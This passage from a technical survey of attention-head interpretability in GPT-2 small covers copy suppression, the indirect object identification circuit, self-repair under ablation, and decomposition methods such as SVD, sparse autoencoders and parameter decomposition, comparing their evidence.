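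### Why the query remains hard to read

The ablation behind the 95.2% for the QK part uses the head's real attention weights, not weights calculated from decoded words. The logit lens only determines which sources to keep. The result therefore shows that nearly all of L10H7's measured effect comes from sources that the model is predicting, but not that the predicted word, as a direction in the query input, produces the attention.

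The team tested that directly with a harsher ablation. For each source token, they recalculated the attention score using only the component of the destination's hidden state along that token's unembedding vector, and left the OV side unchanged. This preserved only 25% of the effect.

They then used the space spanned by the token and its close variants instead of a single vector, and fitted a scaling factor and an offset for every token in the vocabulary. The score on separate test data rose to 61%.

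| How the ablation treats attention | Effect kept |
|---|---|
| Real weights, but only for strongly predicted sources | 95.2% |
| Scores from the token and its variants, with fitted corrections | 61% |
| Scores from the token's unembedding vector alone | 25% |

The improved version has about 100,000 fitted parameters, two for each token, so some of its gain comes from learning which tokens the head tends to attend to. This information can't be read from the query.

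The algebra shows where the rest of the score can come from. Split the destination's hidden state into a multiple of the token's unembedding vector e and a perpendicular remainder u. The pair term of the attention score then has two parts:

x_i W_QK x_j^T = c e W_QK x_j^T + u W_QK x_j^T

The QK table describes the first part. If u also points in a direction that the head responds to, the table can identify the right source but still give a poor estimate of how much attention that source receives.

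In the prompt about Mary and John going to the store, GPT-2 small completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". McDougall and colleagues looked at why L10H7 attends to "Mary" more than to "John". The most important contributions to the query came from two earlier heads that copy "Mary" to the end of the prompt. For both heads, the part of their output perpendicular to the unembedding of "Mary" mattered slightly more than the part along it.

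The perpendicular part doesn't seem to serve an unrelated purpose. If it did, there should be many cases where removing it makes L10H7's attention collapse but removing the readable part does not, and the team found few. They don't know what the perpendicular part represents. In *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a blog post about the study, they call their limited understanding of the query input the study's main limitation.

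Even for a head that responds to predicted words, a single word's direction accounts for only part of the attention score. This may also help explain why projected queries share so few top tokens with other vectors.

### A task with a known answer

The prompt about Mary and John comes from the indirect object identification task, in which the model has to give the name that appears only once. The task is a useful test for projections because Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, had already used interventions to identify which heads in GPT-2 small matter for it. Across 100,000 prompts, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, and the difference averaged 3.56 over all prompts.

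Their main method, path patching, measures a head's influence along a chosen route through the model. To measure the direct influence on the logits, they:

1. ran the model on the original prompt and on a copy with three unrelated names;
2. took one head's output from the second run and inserted it into the first;
3. held all the other heads at their original outputs, so that the change could reach the logits only through the residual stream and the MLP blocks;
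4. measured how the difference between the two names' logits changed.

Replacing the outputs of L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, which Wang and colleagues call name mover heads, sharply lowered the logit difference between the correct and incorrect answers. Replacing the outputs of L10H7 and L11H10 raised it, so these two heads normally reduce the difference.

The team then checked the weights with a copy score. They took the hidden state at each name after the first MLP block, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix, and decoded the result. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the name appeared among the top five tokens. For heads that suppress names, they reversed the sign of the OV matrix first.

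| Heads | Copy score | Average head |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | Above 95% | Below 20% |
| L10H7 and L11H10, sign reversed | 98% | 12% |

The projection and the interventions give consistent results about what these five heads write. But a copy score can't identify the heads that matter for the task, since a head may be able to copy names without attending to them. It also doesn't explain why the name movers copy "Mary" rather than "John".

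Wang and colleagues traced that choice to four heads in layers 7 and 8. At the last token, these heads attend to the second "John" and change the name movers' queries so that the name movers avoid the first one. The four heads pass on both the name and its position. To separate these, the team replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from prompts that had different names or positions. The table shows the resulting difference between the two names' logits.

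| Name information | Original position | Inverted position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting the position information makes the model prefer the wrong name, whereas inverting the name information only halves its preference for the correct one. Vocabulary projection could show that these heads carry "John", but it would miss the more important position information, because no token means "the position of the first John".

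If the explanation is right and GPT-2 finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. One such prompt starts with John and Mary going to the store, adds that Mary had a good day, and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". On such prompts, GPT-2 preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the mistakes.

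### What the flow graph recovered

Katz and Belinkov ran the prompt about Mary and John through their flow graph. The heads that ranked "Mary" near the top were the name movers, and those that ranked it very low were the suppressing heads. The graph also showed that the layer 10 suppressing head drew on the value at "Mary", a detail missing from the table of effects they compared it with.

Producing the graph took one forward pass and no interventions, so it could be a quick way to find heads worth testing. It is limited evidence that projections are reliable, because Katz and Belinkov knew which heads to look for and report the comparison for a single prompt. They acknowledge that they used no causal methods and don't present the graph as a replacement for the earlier experiments.

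In one of its readings, the output of layer 10's attention block decoded to "John", with "Mary" second at about 2%. After the model added this output to the residual stream, "Mary" had a probability of almost 93%. Someone who looked only at the block's decoded output might conclude that the model was about to give the wrong answer.

The graph also couldn't show which heads would take over if the name movers failed. Those heads contribute little in a normal run, so a researcher might not notice them from their labels or the strength of their outputs.

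### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered these backup heads by accident. They removed all three name movers at once and expected the model to fail, but the difference between the names' logits fell by only 5%. Other heads had started to promote the correct name, and the suppressing heads lowered its logit less. This response to an ablation is called self-repair.

Self-repair, in which other heads compensate for a removed head, can make a correct interpretation look wrong. If a head's OV table shows that it copies names, but removing the head barely changes the answer, the head may still have been supplying the name before it was removed.

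Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 learned self-repair from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a model. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it on ordinary text in several families of models:

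self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair on average, but it was rarely complete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes self-repair exceeded the head's direct contribution, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

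Some of the compensation for a removed head happens without any other head or neuron changing its output. Removing a head often makes the final hidden state smaller, so the final layer norm divides by a smaller number and scales up what remains. Direct logit attribution ignores this effect.

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and layer norm's smaller divisor enlarges the remaining 14.5 by 2%. The logit then falls to 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5, so layer norm alone offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for about 30% of self-repair. The effect also depends on the type of ablation. For one head of a small Pythia model, the divisor shrank for every token tested when they set the head's output to zero, but for 91% of tokens when they replaced it with the head's output from another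 text.

In GPT-2 small, copy suppression explains another part of the recovery. When the name movers no longer promote "Mary", L10H7 and L11H10 have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues calculated that these two heads together accounted for 39% of the total recovery in the task with names.

The backup heads, by contrast, normally attend less to a name that the name movers have already copied, so they attend to it more when the name movers are removed. Removing only the direction of the correct name from the name movers' outputs hardly changed what most backup heads contributed, so the readable direction explains little here too.

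### Does the repair exist before the ablation?

The word "repair" suggests that a model reacts to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating heads simply keep doing what they always do. Instead of deleting L9H6 and L9H9, they moved the two heads' outputs in steps from their values on one prompt to their values on the same prompt with the names swapped. They then measured how much each later head contributed to the right answer at each step:

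contribution = own part + γ × λ

λ is 1 for the normal run, 0 halfway and −1 for the full swap. A negative γ means the head counteracts the name movers when they work normally, and does so less as their signal weakens.

Seven of the ten known circuit heads in layers 10 and 11 followed this line, all with a negative γ. L10H7 had the largest γ in magnitude, at −0.89, and the next was −0.13. This fits copy suppression well, since L10H7 suppresses the name more strongly when earlier heads predict it more strongly.

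It is less certain that a straight line describes self-repair in general. The steps used to check the line lay between those used to fit it, so another smooth curve might fit equally well. The GPT-2 test also covers only one task. Rushing and Nanda had studied self-repair on ordinary text and concluded that it probably has no single explanation.

The experiment also shows a problem with mean ablation. An average output is neutral between the two names over many prompts, but it can strongly favour one of them on a particular prompt. The average output fell outside the range between the normal and swapped outputs in 40% of prompt pairs for L9H6 and 8% for L9H9.

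### Controls for ablations

Researchers can limit these distortions by holding later components fixed and measuring only the direct effect, as McDougall and colleagues did for L10H7. They can also find the backup components and remove or freeze them as well.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) took the second approach with the name movers. Removing these heads lowered the difference between the two names' logits only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also froze the backups at their original outputs, the difference fell by a further 0.57. Freezing eight random heads instead lowered it by 0.27 on average, but the result varied so much between runs that it is a weak comparison.

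Their better control tests the method for finding the backups. They ranked every head by how much more its removal matters once the name movers are gone. This ranking separated the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. To check whether any serious damage would expose the same heads, the team searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall effect on the output. Removing the 16 best matches gave an average score of 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

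Completeness needs a separate check, because a partial explanation can perform well. Wang and colleagues kept only the 26 heads in their circuit, replaced the outputs of all others with averages, and retained 87% of the difference between the names' logits. A smaller circuit without the backup and suppressing heads came even closer to the full model's logit difference, but removing the name movers affected it and the full model very differently. The 26-head circuit was also incomplete, because a search found other combinations of heads whose removal produced a similar mismatch.

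Fewer studies in this area use random weights as a control, although Belrose and colleagues used shuffled OV matrices and MAPS used random ones. Ahmad and colleagues applied the idea to connections between components in four larger models. They measured how well one component's output direction aligned with the directions that a later component reads, relative to 2,000 random readers in the same layer. The rank correlation between this alignment and γ ranged from 0.55 to 0.82.

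For the ten later heads in GPT-2 small, only alignment with the query weights predicted the size of γ, with a rank correlation of 0.82, compared with −0.25 for the key weights and −0.26 for the value weights. We would expect this if the name movers affect later heads by changing where those heads attend. However, the alignment measure uses the individual directions that a head's weights read, which depend on the head's arbitrary coordinates, so a measure based on W_QK itself would be safer.

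## Other ways to take the QK and OV matrices apart

Vocabulary projection can describe a head only in terms of tokens, but some of the information heads pass on doesn't correspond to any token. In the task with Mary and John, for example, the name movers respond mainly to the position of the repeated name, which no token expresses. With other methods, researchers first look for important directions in a head's weights or activations, then try to work out what those directions mean.

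### Singular vectors

The singular value decomposition (SVD) needs no text and no training. It writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one terms, and for a head in GPT-2 there are at most 64 of them:

W_QK = Σ_m σ_m u_m v_m^T

The vectors u_m have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the same holds for the vectors v_m. The singular value σ_m is the strength of the term. The pair term of the attention score then becomes

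x_i W_QK x_j^T = Σ_m σ_m (x_i · u_m)(x_j · v_m)

Each term depends on the dot product of the destination with u_m and that of the source with v_m. For W_OV, the same decomposition gives a direction u_m that the head reads and a direction v_m that it writes.

The toy head that matched "France" with "Paris" has a single term. Its singular value is 25, its u is (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) and its v is (0, 0, 0.8, 0.6). u decodes to "France" and "French", v decodes to "Paris" and "Lyon", and the score of "France" for "Paris" is 25 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 16, as before.

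Subheads also split a head into rank-one terms, but they change with the head's arbitrary coordinates, whereas singular vectors don't because they come from the product W_QK. However, the decomposition forces singular vectors to be perpendicular whether or not the model's own features are. If two terms have the same singular value, one can still mix them, as with subheads, without changing the matrix. Merging layer norm's gains into the weights also changes the singular vectors.

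### What one head passes to another

Heads in different layers communicate through the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues proposed measuring this from the weights with a composition score:

CS(W_1, W_2) = ‖W_1 W_2‖ / (‖W_1‖ ‖W_2‖)

The norm here is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. W_1 is the earlier head's W_OV. To test whether the earlier head affects the later head's queries, we set W_2 to the later head's W_QK. For the keys, W_2 is the transpose of that W_QK, and for the values, it is the later head's W_OV.

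Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, tried this on GPT-2 small. Pairs of heads that interact in the task with names didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. The team then split the earlier head's W_OV into its 64 singular terms and scored each one separately. For a single term the formula reduces to

CS = ‖v_m^T W_2‖ / ‖W_2‖

The singular value cancels, so the score depends only on how strongly the later head reads the direction v_m.

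This made the signal much clearer. In each of the four heads that steer the name movers away from the wrong name (L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10), one term's score with the name mover L9H9 stood out. For L8H6, that score was five standard deviations above the average of the head's terms. L3H0, which detects repeated tokens, connects to the four heads through two terms.

To test whether these directions matter, Merullo and colleagues set the singular value of the highest-scoring term to zero, one head at a time. They measured L9H9's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". The difference generally fell by 7 to 14%, though editing L7H3 had little effect.

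In a harsher intervention, the team replaced a head's entire output with a multiple of v_m, the same vector for every prompt. They used 200 prompts, half with Mary's role first and half with John's. Scaling one of L8H10's directions up or down determined whether L9H9 avoided the first name or the second, regardless of which name came first. The vector contains no information about the prompt, so it must represent a position. Other terms and randomly chosen heads had no such effect.

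The directions only partly control the answer. Copying the signal from one prompt to a nearly identical one with the opposite answer reduced the difference between the names' logits by 97.5%. This left the two logits almost equal on average, and the model switched to the other name in only 35% of cases. A vector that earlier researchers had optimised for this purpose caused a switch in 45.1% of cases.

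The same directions also help GPT-2 with longer lists. Merullo and colleagues wrote prompts that name several objects, then repeat all but one in a different order, so that the model has to supply the missing one. They varied the signal along three directions from L7H9 and L8H6 and recorded which object L9H9 attended to. Each region of this three-dimensional space corresponded to one position in the list. With about nine or ten objects, the regions were small and began to break up, which may be why GPT-2 does worse on long lists.

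Setting the signal to the right region raised accuracy from 64% to 86% for three objects, and to about 51% for eight, which is roughly the unaltered model's accuracy with four. The experimenters used the position of the correct answer to choose the region, so the model couldn't make this improvement by itself. The result still shows that L9H9 can use the signal when it arrives in the right form.

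The method worked for queries and values but not for keys. Merullo and colleagues tested induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by attending to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. They found no comparable low-dimensional signal from the heads that supply the keys. They also started with heads whose roles researchers already knew, which makes it much easier to recognise a meaningful direction.

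### Several functions in one head

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, used singular vectors to look inside a head. They added the biases to GPT-2 small's QK, OV and MLP matrices, decomposed all of them, and gave each term a multiplier m between 0 and 1. They then trained only the multipliers, with the loss

loss = KL(P ‖ P_m) + λ Σ m

P is the full model's prediction and P_m is the reduced model's. The first part keeps the predictions the same, and the second pushes multipliers towards zero. When an OV or MLP term is off, the model uses that term's value from a slightly altered prompt instead. The method removes QK terms entirely, because adding a second set of scores before the same softmax would distort the attention.

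| Task | Terms removed | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, reduced model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 91.3% | 79% | 70% | 77% |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 96.8% | 77% | 75% | 86% |
| Giving a larger number | 95.2% | n/a | n/a | 33% |

The low match in the last row may be less serious than it looks, since several numbers can be acceptable answers. For all three tasks, the chosen terms reproduced the model's predictions better than the same method did using random terms or the terms with the largest singular values. So the size of a term's singular value is a poor guide to its importance for a task.

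In the name mover L9H6, several directions with high multipliers responded to different things. The 7th had positive values for names (+2.78 for "Mary" in one prompt) and negative values for actions (−4.17 for "gave"). The 28th responded to names, more strongly at their first mention (5.22 for the first "Kevin" and 2.07 for the second). The 1st had values 20 to 25 times larger at the first token of a text than elsewhere. This direction also appears in other heads and is consistent with the extreme coordinates that Ran-Milo and colleagues found in the hidden state at the first position.

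These labels come from a few prompt templates that contain little besides names, verbs and function words, so the 7th direction might separate nouns from verbs in general. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't established what each direction causes. Their best causal evidence comes from the pronoun task, where some directions raise the logit of "he" or "she" whatever the context. Changing one number along such a direction reversed the model's choice every time.

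### Tracing the attention of a single prompt

A head may use different directions in different texts. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, explain one attention weight at a time with a method called ACC++:

1. Choose a head, a destination and a source that receives a lot of the head's attention.
2. Write the destination's hidden state as a sum of what the embedding, heads and MLP blocks of earlier layers added to it.
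3. Pair each of these contributions o_c with each singular direction u_m of the head's QK matrix. Such a pair, which the team calls a signal, adds σ_m (o_c · u_m)(x_j · v_m) to the score of source j.
4. Rank the signals by their estimated effect on the attention weight, and remove them in that order until the weight falls below a threshold.

The procedure then repeats for the source, using v_m, and for every earlier head it finds. For a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, step 3 gives roughly 7,500 candidates for the destination alone. The ranking accounts for softmax, so a signal counts only if it favours the chosen source over its competitors. An earlier version of the method ignored softmax, and its graphs for the task with names averaged 639 connections in GPT-2 small. ACC++ reduces this to 154, and most of its signals use only one singular direction.

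A language model generates a description of each signal from passages where the signal is strong, and a test then checks whether the description fits those passages better than random ones. Of 13,406 signals from GPT-2 small, 63% passed, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The test is easy to pass, since a description only has to do better than chance, and Franco and colleagues describe the interpretations as suggestive.

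With this method, GPT-2 small's graphs fall into two groups, depending on whether the name to be predicted comes first or second in the opening pair. L9H9 copies the right name in both groups, but the signals it receives differ so much that their cosine similarity is negative. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", where the answer comes second, four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a parallel pair. When the answer comes first, the descriptions are vaguer and mention repeated or parallel structure. Averaging over both kinds of prompt would hide this difference.

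Franco and colleagues don't trace what caused an MLP block to write a signal, so their graphs can stop before they reach the origin of the information. They also set the threshold by a rule of thumb.

### Comparing whole subspaces

The composition score depends mostly on the few directions with the largest singular values. Suppose an earlier head writes in two perpendicular directions with singular values 10 and 1, and a later head reads from two perpendicular directions with the same singular values. The score is 100 / 101 = 0.99 if the heads share only their strong direction, and 1 / 101 = 0.01 if they share only their weak one.

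The projection kernel, the overlap score that Yamagiwa and colleagues used for the heads' subspaces, gives 1 in both cases because it ignores strength. One can calculate it without finding the principal angles:

PK = ‖U^T U′‖²

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span one subspace, and the columns of U′ do the same for the other. If each subspace were spanned by coordinate axes, PK would be the number of axes they share. Multiplying the composition score of the two projection matrices by the dimension of the subspaces, then squaring the result, also gives PK.

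In GPT-2 small, the two measures mostly agree, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89 across all pairs of heads. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Part of this drop is a selection effect, since a pair can qualify by ranking high on only one measure.

A better comparison uses heads with known roles. Yamagiwa and colleagues used each measure to rank 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head, then scored how well each ranking brought 36 heads with known roles to the top. A perfect score is 1, and a random ranking would get about 0.25.

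| What the later head computes | Projection kernel | Composition score |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0.446 | 0.227 |
| Keys | 0.451 | 0.352 |
| Values | 0.289 | 0.215 |

For queries, the composition score did no better than chance, which is consistent with the trouble Merullo and colleagues had with it. The projection kernel's scores are modest, and Procrustes similarity, another measure, reached 0.428 for values. The test counts every other head as an error, although some may have unidentified functions. A large overlap also shows only that one head can write where another reads, not when they do so.

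To label a head, Yamagiwa and colleagues return to the vocabulary. They centre each token's embedding, scale it to length 1, and measure how much of it lies in the head's subspace:

reading of token t = ‖P (e_t − μ)‖ / ‖e_t − μ‖

P projects onto the subspace, and the projection of a random unit vector would have a length of about 0.29. Personal pronouns rank highest for L9H4, and punctuation marks such as "?" and "!" rank highest for L8H5. The top tokens of induction heads are often numbers. Lengths have no sign, so this list doesn't show whether a head promotes or suppresses a token. The team looked for the same words in the heads' outputs on ordinary web text and found nothing meaningful.

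The overlaps led them to an unusual head, L4H7. Many earlier heads write to directions that its values read, and its output overlaps strongly with the directions that later heads' keys read. This suggested that L4H7 reads information from the current token's position and passes it on. Its attention weights confirmed that it mostly attends from each token to itself. It is less clear whether the head passes on anything useful, because the residual stream already carries information forward at the same position. The team didn't test this by removing the head.

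### Features learned from activations

A head can have at most 64 singular terms, but it may respond to many more things than that. Sparse autoencoders allow for this. They are small networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and rebuild each activation from only a few of them:

z = Σ_i f_i d_i + b + error

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer of GPT-2 small. Here z is the concatenation of the weighted averages of values from all 12 heads in a layer, before W_O is applied. Each f_i is zero or positive, and on average at most 21 were active at once. Replacing z with its reconstruction preserved 76 to 99% of each attention block's benefit to the model's predictions. The researchers judged about 80% of the learned directions, or features, they sampled to be interpretable.

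Each direction d_i consists of 12 slices, one per head, and the team measured each head's contribution by the length of its slice. They then examined the ten features most associated with each of the 144 heads. In layers 0 to 3, these features mostly concerned syntax and single words. In layers 4 to 9 they were more abstract, with themes such as reasoning, time and distance, and in the last layer they shifted back towards grammar.

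Only 14 heads had ten closely related features. Kissane and colleagues conclude that about 90% of GPT-2 small's heads have at least two roles. The slice lengths, like the norm of z, depend on the heads' internal coordinates, so the exact features assigned to a head are less certain than the overall conclusion.

Experiments that don't use the autoencoders support some of the findings. L10H2 had features for copying digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and for continuing web addresses after "pic.twitter.com/". Removing L10H2 did more damage on both kinds of prompt than removing any other head in its layer. L5H1 and L5H5 are both induction heads, but L5H1 appeared to need a longer match. When the team altered the earlier text so that only one token matched, L5H1's attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5's still averaged 0.43.

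The autoencoders also suggested that the position signal in the task with names encodes whether the repeated name had stood before or after the word "and", since three important features in layer 5 responded to this. To test the idea, Kissane and colleagues replaced the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with those from altered prompts. When the prompts had different names and extra text both at the start and between the two mentions, but kept the name on the same side of "and", 93% of the logit difference remained. When the only change was replacing "and" with "alongside", just 43% remained.

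This fits the "second item in a parallel pair" signal that Franco and colleagues found. That can't be the whole signal, because in the lists of objects, GPT-2's later heads can point to one of several places, mostly on the same side of "and".

Autoencoders trained on attention outputs don't explain why a head attends where it does, as Kissane and colleagues note. In 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied that question in *Progress on Attention*. They presented their work as preliminary and used an 18-layer model rather than GPT-2.

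They first tested whether the head is the right unit. They trained features that could move information using a mixture of several heads' attention patterns, and compared them with features limited to one head. At the same error, the single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also looked worse and more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. Some of what a layer does is evidently spread across its heads, so a token table for one head can't show it.

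For queries and keys, Jermyn and colleagues tried "QK diagonalization". One encoder turns queries into features and another does the same for keys. The i-th query feature can match only the i-th key feature, and the sum of these matches has to reproduce the head's attention pattern after softmax. Some of the resulting features were easy to interpret, such as induction on surnames or on syllables that start with C or K.

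However, the features didn't describe attention well enough. With one direction per feature, the team couldn't get the normalised error down to about 0.25 while keeping far fewer features active than the head has dimensions. The approximation relied almost entirely on about a thousand induction features, however many others were available. The researchers suspect that a single pair of directions is too simple a unit, and have turned to features with several dimensions.

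### Starting from a known feature

The contrastive covariances of Lee and colleagues, which compare matching with non-matching queries and keys, avoid training, but one has to decide in advance what to look for. Once the method has found the directions for a few features, they divide an attention score into named parts. With the boxes that hold different objects, for example, the query splits as

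q = q_order + q_identity + q_rest

The dot product of each part with a key gives that part's share of the score. In one prompt, identity contributed more than order, and the order part gave some support to the wrong box, which could easily have been missed in the final attention weights. The remainder shows how much the two features leave unexplained. If the directions for order and identity overlap, the shared part is counted toward whichever direction is subtracted first.

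In a toy model with known features, the method recovered the right number of dimensions for two features when the head had ample room for both. When the features needed more dimensions than the head had, the model packed them into shared directions and the method miscounted. The same could happen in GPT-2 if most of its heads have several roles, as the autoencoders suggest. The split of the query in GPT-2 would also depend on the head's internal coordinates.

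### Splitting the weights into interacting parts

Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights into learned parts. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied it to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts, and allow more parts than the matrix has rows or columns. Training has three aims: the parts should add up to the original weights, only a few should be needed for each input, and removing any combination of the others should not change the output. During training, an adversary searches for the combinations whose removal would change the output most.

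The last requirement discourages parts that only memorise particular inputs. The method used about 6,500 to 7,000 parts in every run, although the number available ranged from half to four times that of the main run. Transcoders, a method similar to sparse autoencoders, used nearly every extra feature they were given.

For a head's queries and keys, the decomposition gives

W_Q = Σ_c a_c b_c

W_K = Σ_d f_d g_d

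W_QK = Σ_c Σ_d (b_c · g_d) a_c f_d^T

The columns a_c and f_d are directions in the residual stream, and all heads in the layer share them. The rows b_c and g_d belong to one head. Any query part can therefore interact with any key part, whereas SVD pairs each direction with exactly one other. The strength of an interaction, b_c · g_d, doesn't depend on the head's internal coordinates, but in this model it does depend on the distance between the tokens, because the model encodes position by rotating queries and keys.

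Layer 1 used only 15 query parts and 48 key parts. One query part and one key part were active on nearly every token, and in several heads this pair interacted most strongly at short distances. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed that query part, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply in every head that had paid much attention to them. Removing any other query part made no visible difference. The experiment shows that one mechanism operates in many heads, whereas researchers would usually assign this behaviour to L1H1, which gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token.

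Other pairs depend on words. One query part responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and matches a key part for "it". Together they link the verb to its subject in phrases such as "it is", though they sometimes attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. A token table might have found the same association, but it would have no entry for the always-active pair, whose effect depends on distance rather than words.

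It is unclear whether this method works for larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested it on one MLP matrix of Gemma-2-2B. They gave a language model four texts that activated a part of the matrix and one that didn't, and it had to pick the odd one out. It was right 20% of the time, which is chance, compared with 62% for parts found by their own method, ASPD.

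ASPD ties each part of the weights to a feature in the activations. The same sparse code rebuilds the hidden state and determines which parts are switched on. Those parts are trained to reproduce the output of the matrix they come from, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues train partly on the model's final output. In the task with names, ASPD found parts of L3H0 and L5H5 that detect the repeated name and feed into L8H6, in line with earlier experiments.

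Cao and colleagues left out the requirement that unneeded parts be removable in any combination, after finding that it had mixed or negative effects on their results. Without it, there is less reason to think that a part is a separate mechanism rather than a convenient way to rebuild the matrix.

### How the methods compare

Vocabulary projection is still useful for labeling what some of these methods find. All of the projection kernel's labels come from it. Kissane and colleagues looked at the tokens each feature promotes as well as example texts, and the "he" and "she" directions are named after the logits they change. But for the methods that handle queries and keys best, the labels mostly come from texts or from categories chosen beforehand.

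| Method | Needs text | Needs training | Treatment of queries and keys | Strongest test | Labels from the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token tables | No | No | A score for each pair of tokens | Removing heads chosen from OV tables ended GPT-2 xl's ability to name capitals | Yes |
| Singular vectors between heads | Only for tests | No | How strongly a QK matrix reads each direction | One fixed vector decided which name L9H9 avoided | No |
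| Singular vectors with multipliers | Yes | Yes | Paired directions | Changing one number reversed "he" and "she" | Partly |
| ACC++ | One prompt | No | Paired directions, traced to earlier components | Removing signals often affected performance in the task with names | No |
| Projection kernel | No | No | Separate subspaces | Ranked heads with known roles above others | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs | Yes | Yes | None | Prompts that kept a name's side of "and" preserved 93% of the logit difference | Partly |
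| QK diagonalization | Yes | Yes | Paired features | Reproduced attention patterns, but with a large error | No |
| Contrastive covariances | Yes, in matched groups | No | Directions for features chosen in advance | Swapping parts of two keys moved much of the attention | No |
| Parameter decomposition | Yes | Yes | Any query part with any key part | Removing one query part cut attention to recent tokens across heads | No |
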